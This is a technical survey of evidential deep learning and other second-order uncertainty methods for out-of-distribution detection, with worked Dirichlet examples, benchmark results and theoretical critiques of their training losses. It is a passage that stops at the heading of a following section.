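# Limitations of evidential and second-order methods for out-of-distribution detection in deep learning

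## Evidential networks and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to every picture, even if the picture shows something else. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging such inputs. Evidential deep learning (EDL) methods train one neural network to output a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities, instead of only the class probabilities. Users treat a widely spread distribution as a warning that the input is unlike the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for such warnings with a self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene or object that was not in its training data.

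### In and out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Any two collections of photographs differ a little, so "different" needs a stricter definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, requires near-complete separation. For any fraction below 1, there must be a region of inputs and labels that holds more than that fraction of the OOD probability and almost none of the ID probability. Photographs of cars meet this condition relative to a dataset of labelled animals.

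Test data can differ from training data in two ways. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not the set of labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when contrast and brightness are different. Semantic shift introduces new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle appearing before a system that has no bicycle class. New classes nearly always look different too, so, as Yang and colleagues note, a shift in the labels also shifts the inputs.

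Researchers have not agreed on whether covariate shift alone makes an input OOD. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the first work to include covariate shift in OOD detection treated all covariate-shifted images as OOD, while later benchmarks treat them as ID. Zhang and colleagues take the later view, since a good classifier should still label a blurry image of a dog as a dog. The choice affects a detector's score, because flagging blurry images as OOD is counted as correct under the earlier convention and as an error under the later one.

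OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets because both also show specific objects. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), street-view house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift. ImageNet's thousand categories are too varied to divide its OOD sets by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

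A detector gives each input an uncertainty score and flags the input as OOD when the score reaches a threshold. The most common measure of a detector, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more uncertain than a random ID input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs. On their 9,000 ID test images for CIFAR-10, an FPR@95 of 0.30 would mean 2,700 images wrongly flagged.

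Yang and colleagues treat the in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positives. This choice does not affect AUROC, provided the score is also reversed, but it changes FPR@95 to the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs. Several early evidential papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR or AUC-PR). Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test set, which need not be 0.5, so AUPR and AUROC figures are not directly comparable.

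### Uncertainty about probabilities

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as with the toss of a fair coin, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) explain that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection became a standard test of epistemic uncertainty because an input from a distribution absent from the training data is the clearest case of ignorance, so a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher there than on familiar inputs.

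An ordinary classifier is a first-order predictor. It maps each input to one vector of class probabilities, such as (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). A second-order predictor maps each input to a distribution over these vectors, or to a set of them. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) explains how a second-order distribution can separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. With three classes, the possible probability vectors fill a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one class. The distribution should concentrate near a corner for a clear, familiar input, and at the centre for a familiar input that could belong to any of the classes. For an unfamiliar input, it should be flat across the whole triangle.

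With three classes, a distribution over class probabilities that is concentrated at the centre has the same mean as a flat one, one third for each class. A first-order predictor that outputs only this mean therefore gives the same output for an ambiguous input, represented by the concentrated distribution, as for an unfamiliar input, represented by the flat one. No function of that output can distinguish the two inputs, but the spread of the distribution can be used to do so.

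Malinin and Gales distinguish three kinds of uncertainty instead of the usual two: data (aleatoric) uncertainty, model uncertainty about the network's parameters, and distributional uncertainty, which arises from a mismatch between training and test data. Bayesian accounts treat distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty.

### From logits to vacuity

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced the method that became standard EDL. It changes little in the network itself. A classifier for K classes normally ends in K real numbers, the logits, and a softmax function that exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to 1. Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that has no negative outputs, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs are the evidence, e_1 to e_K, one non-negative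 number per class. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard second-order distribution for classification:

α_k = e_k + 1, and S = α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K.

The Dirichlet density at a probability vector p is proportional to the product of the terms p_k, each raised to the power α_k − 1. When every α_k is 1, the exponents are zero and the density is flat. As S grows with the proportions held fixed, the density tightens around its mean. The evidence can be read as a count of observations, because in Bayesian statistics each observation of class k adds 1 to α_k.

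The parameters give both a prediction and a measure of ignorance. The prediction is the mean of the distribution, α_k / S for class k, and the measure of ignorance is the vacuity, K / S. Sensoy and colleagues took vacuity from subjective logic, a formal theory of opinions in which each class receives a belief mass e_k / S and the vacuity is what remains of a total mass of 1. In their example with ten classes, a belief of 0.8 in one class leaves a vacuity of 0.2, which means S = 50 and 40 units of evidence for that class. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) stresses that vacuity depends on the number of classes as well as on the evidence.

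Mutual information is a common alternative score. It is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the probability vectors that the Dirichlet distribution would produce, or total uncertainty minus expected data uncertainty. Malinin and Gales derive a closed form, so nobody has to draw samples. Writing m_k for α_k / S and ψ for the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), it is

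I = −Σ m_k [ln m_k − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(S + 1)].

Three cases with K = 3 show how the scores behave. Entropies and mutual information are in nats (natural logarithms).

| Evidence | Parameters α | S | Mean prediction | Entropy of the mean | Vacuity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (17, 0, 0) | (18, 1, 1) | 20 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.15 | 0.042 |
| (9, 8, 0) | (10, 9, 1) | 20 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.856 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
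| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 1 | 0.265 |

With evidence (17, 0, 0), the network has plenty of support for one class. With (9, 8, 0), the label is uncertain because classes 1 and 2 are almost level. The vacuity is 0.15 in both cases, since it depends only on the total evidence. This is the intended behaviour for OOD detection, because an image halfway between two known classes is difficult but familiar and should not be flagged as OOD. With no evidence, the vacuity reaches its maximum of 1. Mutual information gives nearly the same ordering, but is slightly higher for the divided evidence than for the first case. The entropy of the mean prediction more than doubles from the first case to the second, so it mixes ambiguity between known classes with lack of evidence.

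### The classification families and their losses

The labels in a training set don't specify how uncertain the network should be. Ordinary training does not fix the total evidence, S, either. As Malinin and Gales point out, multiplying every α_k by the same number leaves the mean unchanged, so the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the mean, does not constrain S. Each family of evidential classifiers therefore needs another way to set the spread, and the families differ mainly in how they do this.

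**Standard EDL.** For an input with correct label vector y (1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere), Sensoy and colleagues minimise

Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1) + λ_t · KL[Dir(α′) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)].

The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the Dirichlet with parameters α′ is from a flat Dirichlet. The parameters α′ are the same as α except that the correct class's parameter is reset to 1, so the term penalizes only evidence for wrong classes. Its weight λ_t rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty from the start could push difficult examples to zero evidence before the network learned them.

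Suppose that class 1 is correct in the three cases above. The two sums together come to about 0.02 for evidence (17, 0, 0), 0.48 for (9, 8, 0) and 0.83 for no evidence. Once λ_t is 1, the penalty adds 2.12 to the divided case, where 8 units of evidence support the wrong class, and nothing to the other two. Divided evidence then has a higher loss than no evidence. This matches the stated aim of Sensoy and colleagues, who wanted total evidence to shrink towards zero for any example that the network cannot classify correctly. They also tried two logarithmic data terms, but dropped them because they produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) still describes standard EDL with the same parameters and the same gradually rising penalty.

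**Prior Networks.** Malinin and Gales tell the network outright what to output in both situations. Training uses ID examples together with a set of OOD examples, and the loss is a sum of two KL divergences:

average over ID inputs of KL[sharp Dirichlet at the correct class ‖ output] + average over OOD inputs of KL[flat Dirichlet ‖ output].

The user sets how sharp the target distribution is for in-distribution inputs. The original Prior Networks experiments used a Dirichlet parameter sum of 100 for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD training set. For MNIST they used a sum of 1,000 and synthetic OOD images generated by a statistical model of the digits. A later version by the same two researchers reverses the direction of the KL divergence used in training. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes this family of models as a way to emulate an ensemble with a single network.

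**Posterior Networks.** Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, objected to the need for OOD training examples, which in most applications nobody can collect in advance. Their PostNet derives evidence from density. An encoder network compresses the input to a short feature vector z. For each class, a normalizing flow (a flexible model of a probability density) estimates how common such features are within the class, and the evidence is

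e_k = N_k · P(z | k),

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k. The design rests on the fact that a density integrates to 1. The evidence for a class is thus a fixed budget of N_k units spread over the feature space, and high evidence near the training data forces low evidence elsewhere. The loss is the expected cross-entropy under the predicted Dirichlet distribution minus a small multiple of that distribution's entropy. The cross-entropy part builds up confidence on observed data and the entropy part favours spread.

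*Natural Posterior Network* (NatPN; Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) simplifies PostNet by fitting a single density to all the features instead of one per class. NatPN uses this density to compute the total amount of evidence n, and a separate linear layer outputs ordinary class probabilities χ_k. The Dirichlet parameters are then α_k = 1 + nχ_k, which divides the evidence among the classes in proportion to their probabilities. The loss has the same form as PostNet's. NatPN can also predict counts and continuous quantities.

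### Other second-order methods

Evidential networks came later than second-order predictors such as Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution on the network's weights and update it with the training data. Each plausible setting of the weights gives its own class probabilities for an input, and the disagreement among them represents epistemic uncertainty. The exact calculation is intractable for large networks, so users approximate it with a limited number of samples. Dropout, a popular approximation, switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the pass several times. More exact approximations can take much more computation. Charpentier and colleagues cite one that ran on 512 specialised processors for tens of thousands of passes through the data.

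A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random initial weights. Suppose two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on a two-class problem. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if both had output (0.5, 0.5), but they disagree only in the first case. Mutual information, computed over the ensemble's members instead of draws from a Dirichlet distribution, is 0.37 nats in the first case and 0 in the second.

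Credal methods represent uncertainty with a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that the model treats as possible, instead of a second-order distribution. For example, the set might contain every distribution in which the probability of "cat" is between 0.3 and 0.7. *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Manchingal (2025), uses the width of such a set to measure epistemic uncertainty. The thesis also notes that Bayesian models are usually evaluated with mutual information and deep ensembles with variance, which makes systematic comparison difficult. Results in this literature always depend on both the method and the score used to measure its uncertainty.

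### The appeal of evidential networks and their early results

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) lists the advantages that proponents had claimed for evidential methods. Proponents said these methods require less computation because they use one network and one forward pass, while an ensemble needs several networks and a Bayesian method needs repeated sampling. They also claimed strong results on practical tasks, especially OOD detection, and the ability to report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Most of the methods, though not Prior Networks, also need no OOD examples in training.

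The first evidence came from plots by Sensoy and colleagues. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and tested it on notMNIST, a set of letters. They then trained a larger version on five classes of CIFAR-10 (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested it on the other five. In both tests they plotted the distribution of predictive entropy on the unfamiliar images, and the evidential network's entropies lay closer to the maximum than those of dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on familiar images was 99.3% on MNIST and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 99.3% and 79% for the ensemble. They called the success on OOD inputs "unprecedented". The paper gives no AUROC for these tests. They also scored every method by entropy to compare them on the same measure, so the tests did not use vacuity.

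Malinin and Gales reported AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, their Prior Network reached 0.985, a plain network scored by its entropy reached 0.908, and dropout reached 0.906. Tiny ImageNet is harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10 because it also shows real objects, and the figures there were 0.946, 0.887 and 0.892 respectively. The Prior Network was scored by differential entropy, the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, which is highest when the density is flat.

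One experiment with Prior Networks made MNIST digits hard to tell apart by adding heavy noise, then tested how well detectors could pick out Omniglot, a set of characters from other scripts. The plain network's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.584 because entropy was high on the familiar digits as well. With differential entropy as the score, the Prior Network's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.998. Entropy and mutual information both failed in this test, so the gain depended on the score as well as the network.

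Charpentier and colleagues reported PostNet's results as AUC-PR, with ID inputs as the positives. On Sensorless Drive, a tabular dataset with eleven classes, two of which were held out as OOD, PostNet scored 0.887, an ensemble 0.506 and the better of two Prior Networks 0.381. They trained the Prior Networks with random noise as OOD data, arguing that real OOD examples would not be available in practice. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with the same architecture for every method, PostNet scored 0.777, dropout 0.537 and the better Prior Network 0.494. This last score is far below the 0.985 reported for a Prior Network two years earlier, partly because the measures differ and partly because the earlier network was trained on CIFAR-100.

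A year later, the results in the tests that accompanied NatPN were more mixed. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, an ordinary ensemble had an AUC-PR of 0.825, ahead of PostNet at 0.792 and NatPN at 0.778. By the same measure, NatPN beat the ensemble on photographs of faces, by 0.769 to 0.742, and on images with unscaled pixel values, 255 times too large, by 0.949 to 0.892. An ensemble of several NatPN models beat both the ordinary ensemble and the single NatPN model on all three tests, with 0.832, 0.821 and 0.989, but it gave up the saving in computation. Charpentier and colleagues described NatPN's classification results as on a par with the best single-pass methods, and for many users, nearly matching an ensemble with a fraction of the computation was enough reason to choose it.

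Evidential networks have been used on much more than toy images. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) cites a range of applications, including chest X-rays, hyperspectral images with unknown classes, mitochondria in electron microscopy, depth from stereo cameras, and the recognition of names in text.

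## Proofs about what second-order training losses reward

Early tests suggested that evidential networks could flag unfamiliar images, but did not explain why the spread should distinguish them. From 2022 onwards, several theorists studied this question by analysing the loss function. They assumed that training reaches the lowest possible loss and asked what spread the network would then produce.

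An ordinary classifier can learn class probabilities from training data that contain only labels, because the log loss (−ln p_y for an observed label y) and the squared error, or Brier score, are strictly proper scoring rules. This means that, on average over the labels, the true class probabilities give a lower loss than any other prediction. The hope behind evidential deep learning was that, with a suitable loss, a network could learn the spread in the same way.

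### Averaged losses and the coin

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a network can learn class probabilities from labels because the labels are sampled from those probabilities. To learn a second-order distribution in the same way, it would need a sample of probability vectors drawn from that distribution. No such sample can exist, even in principle, because the true class probabilities for a given input are one fixed vector. The spread of the second-order distribution describes the learner's ignorance rather than anything in the data, so the loss itself must reward the network for reporting it.

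Evidential losses mostly start from an average. If Q is the predicted distribution over probability vectors p, and ℓ is a first-order loss, the data term is

L(Q, y) = E_Q[ℓ(p, y)].

Standard EDL uses squared error for ℓ, and PostNet uses cross-entropy. Both are convex, so Jensen's inequality gives ℓ(m, y) ≤ E_Q[ℓ(p, y)], where m is the mean of Q. Replacing Q with a point mass at m therefore never raises the loss, and always lowers it if ℓ is strictly convex.

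A coin shows the effect. Suppose that a learner has seen seven heads in ten tosses and predicts a two-class Dirichlet distribution with mean (0.7, 0.3) and parameter sum S. Its average squared error over the ten tosses is

0.42 × (1 + 1/(S + 1)).

This is 0.458 at S = 10 and 0.424 at S = 100, and it falls towards 0.42 as S grows. The formula is the same for 70,000 heads in 100,000 tosses. We should be far more certain about the coin after 100,000 tosses than after ten, but the loss favours complete certainty in both cases.

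Bengs and colleagues turned this into a theorem by setting two requirements for the distribution that minimises the loss. First, its expected uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, it should converge to a point mass at the true probabilities. An averaged convex loss fails the first requirement because its minimiser is already a point mass after the first toss, so the uncertainty cannot fall any further. The proof assumes that the learner may choose any second-order distribution and finds the best one. Concave losses, which are rare in machine learning, do even worse, because after more heads than tails the minimiser puts all its mass on a coin that always lands heads.

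This pull towards certainty weakens as S grows. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) proved in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* that, for smooth losses, the averaged loss differs from the loss at the mean by a term that shrinks like 1/(S + 1). In the coin example, raising S from 100 to 1,000 lowers the loss by only 0.004. They proposed dropping the term and training on the loss at the mean. On a spoken-keyword task, this gave accuracy and selective prediction comparable to ordinary EDL. Dropping the term removes the pull but, like the usual cross-entropy loss, leaves S unconstrained. An ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of this method, with the exponentials of its logits as Dirichlet parameters.

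### The weight of the penalty

Evidential methods rarely use the averaged loss alone. They add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution:

L(Q, y) = E_Q[ℓ(p, y)] + λ · KL[Q ‖ flat].

This penalty is the same as PostNet's entropy reward up to a constant. It prevents the collapse to a point, but the learner's apparent uncertainty then depends partly on the weight λ, which the user picks.

The coin's bias also matters. If the coin is heavily biased, a flat distribution includes many bad predictions, so concentrating it lowers the loss. If the coin is fair, a flat distribution incurs only slightly more loss than certainty that the probability is one half. A learner that knows the coin is fair may then still report a wide spread. Bengs and colleagues suggest reading such a report as "knowing the prediction does not matter", which is different from ignorance. They also point out that the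 penalty applies to every training example. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the prior counts once and its influence fades as data accumulate, whereas here each new example adds another copy of the prior.

Bengs and colleagues claimed to prove that too large a λ keeps the minimiser from converging to the truth, and that too small a λ lets it collapse to a point mass at every sample size. Shen and colleagues found the same error in both proofs, which set the entropy of a point mass to 0. Its differential entropy is minus infinity, so a point mass carries an infinite penalty for every positive λ. The claim about small λ is therefore false, and the claim about large λ should extend to every fixed positive λ, since none lets the minimiser converge to a point mass.

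In simulations for the 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues computed the best second-order distribution for coin tosses and measured its entropy on a scale from 0 (a point mass) to 9.967 (flat). For a fair coin and no penalty, the entropy was 0 at every sample size. With λ = 0.1 it fell from 7.382 after ten tosses to 1.575 after 100,000, and with λ = 10 it fell from 9.958 to 4.870. The larger λ kept the entropy higher. The uncertainty still shrank with more data, although the paper concludes that it does not. This is probably because the entropies depend on the ratio of sample size to λ. The value 6.530, for example, appears both for 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and for 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. That pattern would arise if the penalty counted once for the whole sample, as in Bayesian learning, but in the stated loss it counts at every toss.

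### Honest reports of a belief

These results concern particular losses, so a better one might still exist. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss rewards truthful reporting of the spread, as the log loss does for probabilities. They considered a learner whose belief about the class probabilities p is a distribution Q, and who reports a distribution R. The learner believes that p is drawn from Q and the label y is then drawn from p. A second-order loss is proper if reporting R = Q minimises the expected loss under this belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

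The difficulty is visible in the expected loss itself. Taking the expectation over p and then over y gives

Σ m_k · L(R, k),

where m_k is the mean probability of class k under Q. The spread of the belief has dropped out. Compare someone who is certain that a coin is fair with someone who has no idea about the coin and holds a flat belief. Both expect heads with probability one half, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. The same reports are therefore best for both, and no loss can make honesty the unique best policy for each of them.

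Bengs and colleagues proved a different kind of result, with conditions on the loss. They showed that no loss is proper if it is almost continuous and ranks reports by the mean probability they give the observed label. They also showed that a loss is not proper if it sometimes scores a report better even though it gives that label less mean probability, provided that a further inequality holds for the other labels. Their example is losses that pull strongly towards the flat distribution. They say these conditions do not cover every possible loss.

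The part about ranking by mean probability is too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the reported mean satisfies its conditions, and an honest report minimises it, but so does every other report with the same mean. That loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it gives no reason to report one spread over another. The argument from the expected loss needs none of these conditions and shows that no loss comparing a report with a single label can be strictly proper.

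Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to scoring a distribution over probabilities against a label, when the probabilities themselves are never observed. They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and needs a prior. Shen and colleagues reply that the negative result is limited in scope, because one can train on probability vectors instead of labels. Distillation methods do this by fitting a single Dirichlet network to the predictions of an ensemble's members. The reply is right for distillation, since the ensemble supplies the probabilities, but it does not apply to standard EDL or PostNet, whose losses still take a label.

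### Comparison with a reference distribution

Because there is no true second-order distribution to compare against, a critic needs another standard of faithfulness. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed one from classical statistics. Their reference distribution at an input x is the distribution of predictions for x that would result from drawing many training sets of size N from the same source and training an ordinary classifier on each. It is wide where the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set, and it narrows as N grows. Jürgens and colleagues do not call it the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network and the training method, but they argue that a second-order network of the same kind should come close to it.

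They then divided evidential losses into inner and outer losses. An inner loss is computed from the average of the probabilities over Q. An outer loss is the average over Q of the loss for each p, as in the coin example.

For Dirichlet networks, an inner loss depends only on the mean, like the losses of Hayta and colleagues, so it does not determine the spread. With an outer loss and no penalty, predicting a point mass at every training input is one way to minimise the loss, if the first-order loss is convex and the network can approximate any function. This extends the coin result to networks with inputs, and to regression and count data.

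With a penalty, the theorem is weaker. For any source of data, the learned distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input, but this doesn't rule out a λ that works well. The reasoning in the proof is more informative. Jürgens and colleagues rewrite the penalty as a constraint on the total uncertainty over the training inputs, which they call an "uncertainty budget". λ sets the size of this budget, which need not match the amount that the reference distribution would require.

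Their classification experiment used a single input variable x between 0 and 0.5, with the probability of a positive label rising from 0.5 at the ends of the interval to 0.9 in the middle. They drew training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and estimated each reference distribution from 100 resampled sets. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers and 32 neurons, and differed only in their output.

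The outer loss without a penalty gave very narrow confidence bands at every sample size. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for values of x beyond the training data. Changing λ between 0 and 0.5 did not remove the difference. Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights. With the outer loss, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the inner loss, they varied widely between runs, as expected if the loss does not determine them. A penalty slowed the growth and reduced the variation. The experiment is very small, and it has to be artificial because the reference distribution requires fresh samples from a known source.

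### The shared target

Shen and colleagues replaced "differs from the reference" with an exact formula. Their proof is short enough to give for the Dirichlet case. Fix an input x and let η_k be the true probability of class k there. Let Dir(α⁰) be the prior, usually flat, with every parameter equal to 1. Averaged over the labels, the log loss with a penalty is

J(Q) = −Σ η_k E_Q[ln p_k] + λ · KL[Q ‖ Dir(α⁰)].

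Divide by λ, write ν = 1/λ, and spell out the divergence as an expectation:

J(Q)/λ = E_Q[ln Q(p) − ln Dir(p; α⁰) − Σ νη_k ln p_k].

The last sum multiplies the prior's density by p_k to the power νη_k for each class. This raises the exponents from α⁰_k − 1 to α⁰_k + νη_k − 1, which are those of another Dirichlet distribution. Hence

J(Q)/λ = KL[Q ‖ Dir(α⁰ + νη(x))] + a constant.

A KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the unique minimiser is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters α⁰ + νη(x). These are the prior parameters α⁰ plus a fixed amount of evidence ν, with ν divided among the classes in proportion to their true probabilities.

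Several methods share this target despite their different motivations. Belief Matching, which is derived from variational inference, minimises exactly this loss. So do PostNet and NatPN, because rewarding entropy is the same as penalising divergence from the flat prior, up to a constant. The later Prior Network, which uses the reversed KL divergence, has the same target on its ID examples. The original Prior Network has a different target because its divergence runs in the other direction, so its loss fits the network to a mixture of sharp Dirichlets, one for each possible label.

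In an example with three classes and a flat prior, one familiar input clearly belongs to class 1, and another is equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 2.

| True label probabilities | ν | Target parameters | S | Vacuity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 | (11, 1, 1) | 13 | 0.23 | 0.065 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 10 | (6, 6, 1) | 13 | 0.23 | 0.069 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 100 | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
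| (½, ½, 0) | 100 | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

The clear and the ambiguous input have the same vacuity (reported ignorance), as the designers of evidential networks intended. But vacuity depends only on ν. The number of training examples does not appear in the target, and lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts vacuity from 0.23 to 0.03 without any new knowledge.

In the coin example, a Bayesian who starts from a flat prior has S = 2 + N after N tosses, whereas the evidential loss gives S = 2 + ν whether N is ten or 100,000. Setting λ = 1/N would reproduce the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues had considered a λ that shrinks as the sample grows, but objected that the user would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. A single λ also poses a problem for real inputs, because some regions contain many more relevant examples than others.

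The formula also accounts for the width of the bands in the experiment by Jürgens and colleagues. They set λ to 0.01, which means ν = 100, so S should be 102 at every training input. Where the true probability is one half, the 95% interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.60 whether the training set has 100 examples or 1,000. Shen and colleagues saw similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, where average mutual information hardly changed as the training set grew.

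The formula does not cover standard EDL. Standard EDL uses squared error instead of the log loss, which still gives a fixed target, but Shen and colleagues could not write that target in closed form. Standard EDL also penalises only the evidence for wrong classes, whereas they analysed a version that penalises all the evidence.

Despite these differences, the best α is still independent of sample size. Any loss that depends only on the parameters α and one label has the expected value Σ η_k L(α, k) at x, so the best α depends on x only through η(x). When Sensoy and colleagues' loss is minimised numerically for three classes, with the penalty at full weight, the best total evidence for the clear input is unlimited and vacuity tends to 0. For the evenly ambiguous input, the best evidence is only about 0.25 for each of the two classes, which makes S about 3.5 and vacuity about 0.86. At its optimum,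 standard EDL therefore treats an ambiguous but familiar input as almost unknown, and a vacuity threshold below 0.86 would flag it as OOD.

### Consequences for detection

These targets apply only to inputs that the training distribution can produce, because the expected loss is an average over that distribution and an input with zero probability adds nothing to it. If two networks both output the ideal S = 13 on every familiar input, their training losses are identical, even if one outputs S = 3 on photographs of a new class and the other outputs S = 1,000. Yet the first network detects the new class perfectly, while the second rates every photograph of it as more familiar than the training data. If a network trained without OOD examples does separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, the separation must come from something else, such as the architecture, the features it learned, or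 the path that training took.

Prior Networks are different because their loss has an explicit OOD term. In the reversed version this term has the flat prior as its target, so an input that only the OOD training set can produce should receive no evidence and a vacuity of 1. Where the two training distributions overlap, the same algebra gives a total evidence of

ν · f(x) / (f(x) + γ g(x)),

where f and g are the densities of the ID and OOD training inputs and γ is the weight of the OOD term. Evidence then has a clear meaning, as a comparison between the two training sets. It still says nothing about an input that resembles neither of them.

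Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty. An energy-based detector sums the exponentials of an ordinary classifier's logits and uses the negative logarithm of that sum, called the energy, as its score. Training lowers the energy on familiar inputs and raises it on a set of OOD examples. If the exponentials of the logits serve as Dirichlet parameters, the sum is S, and the evidential targets correspond to energies of about −ln ν for familiar inputs and −ln K for unfamiliar ones. This comparison explains how a method could detect OOD inputs without measuring ignorance, but it depends on training with OOD examples, which most evidential methods don't use.

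Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection doesn't require faithful uncertainty, only a relative measure that is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and they think this probably explains these methods' strong results. For example, doubling S for every input would change each vacuity but leave the AUROC unchanged, and a spread that ignores sample size can still rank inputs well. A failure to match the reference distribution therefore doesn't prove that a detector fails.

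But the reply does not explain why the ranking should be right. Under the shared target, every familiar input, common or rare, has the same S, so the loss does not rank inputs by familiarity within the training distribution, or rank inputs outside it at all. Jürgens and colleagues hypothesize that the scores might act as density estimates in the network's feature space, but they say this needs more research, and it does not follow from their theorems.

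Work from 2026 has mostly reinterpreted the proofs or worked around them. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as the result of a tempered Bayesian update, in which each observation counts as τ observations. They derive τ as the inverse of the penalty's weight, which makes it the same quantity as ν. They assign vacuity to distributional uncertainty, the third kind that Malinin and Gales had distinguished, and show that for large S the mutual information is close to (K − 1)/(2S), so vacuity and mutual information carry nearly the same information. This gives EDL a consistent Bayesian vocabulary, but Liu and colleagues also accept the main point, that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They place the missing epistemic uncertainty in a distribution over the network's weights, which a single trained network does not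 have.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines a property that can be tested on labelled data. A two-class predictor is "epistemically calibrated" if, among all the inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the share of positive labels equals that distribution's mean. Hoarau proves that the spread of such a predictor carries no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. The condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs by their mean alone, and it can expose a network whose probabilities are wrong specifically where its spread is wide. But it does not determine what the spread should be, because a predictor with the correct means passes whether S is 2 at every input or 2,000. It also does not test detection, because it involves only labels and not whether an input came from the training distribution.

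*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to estimate relevance from users' clicks, takes a more pragmatic approach. It accepts the proofs by Bengs and by Jürgens and their colleagues, but keeps the method as a "useful heuristic", with an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse to a point. Early stopping matters because these theorems all describe a minimum. If training stops before reaching it, the network's spread may depend on how quickly it learned different examples, and that could carry some information about familiarity. The proofs neither establish nor exclude this.

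## Mathematical arguments about inputs far from the training data

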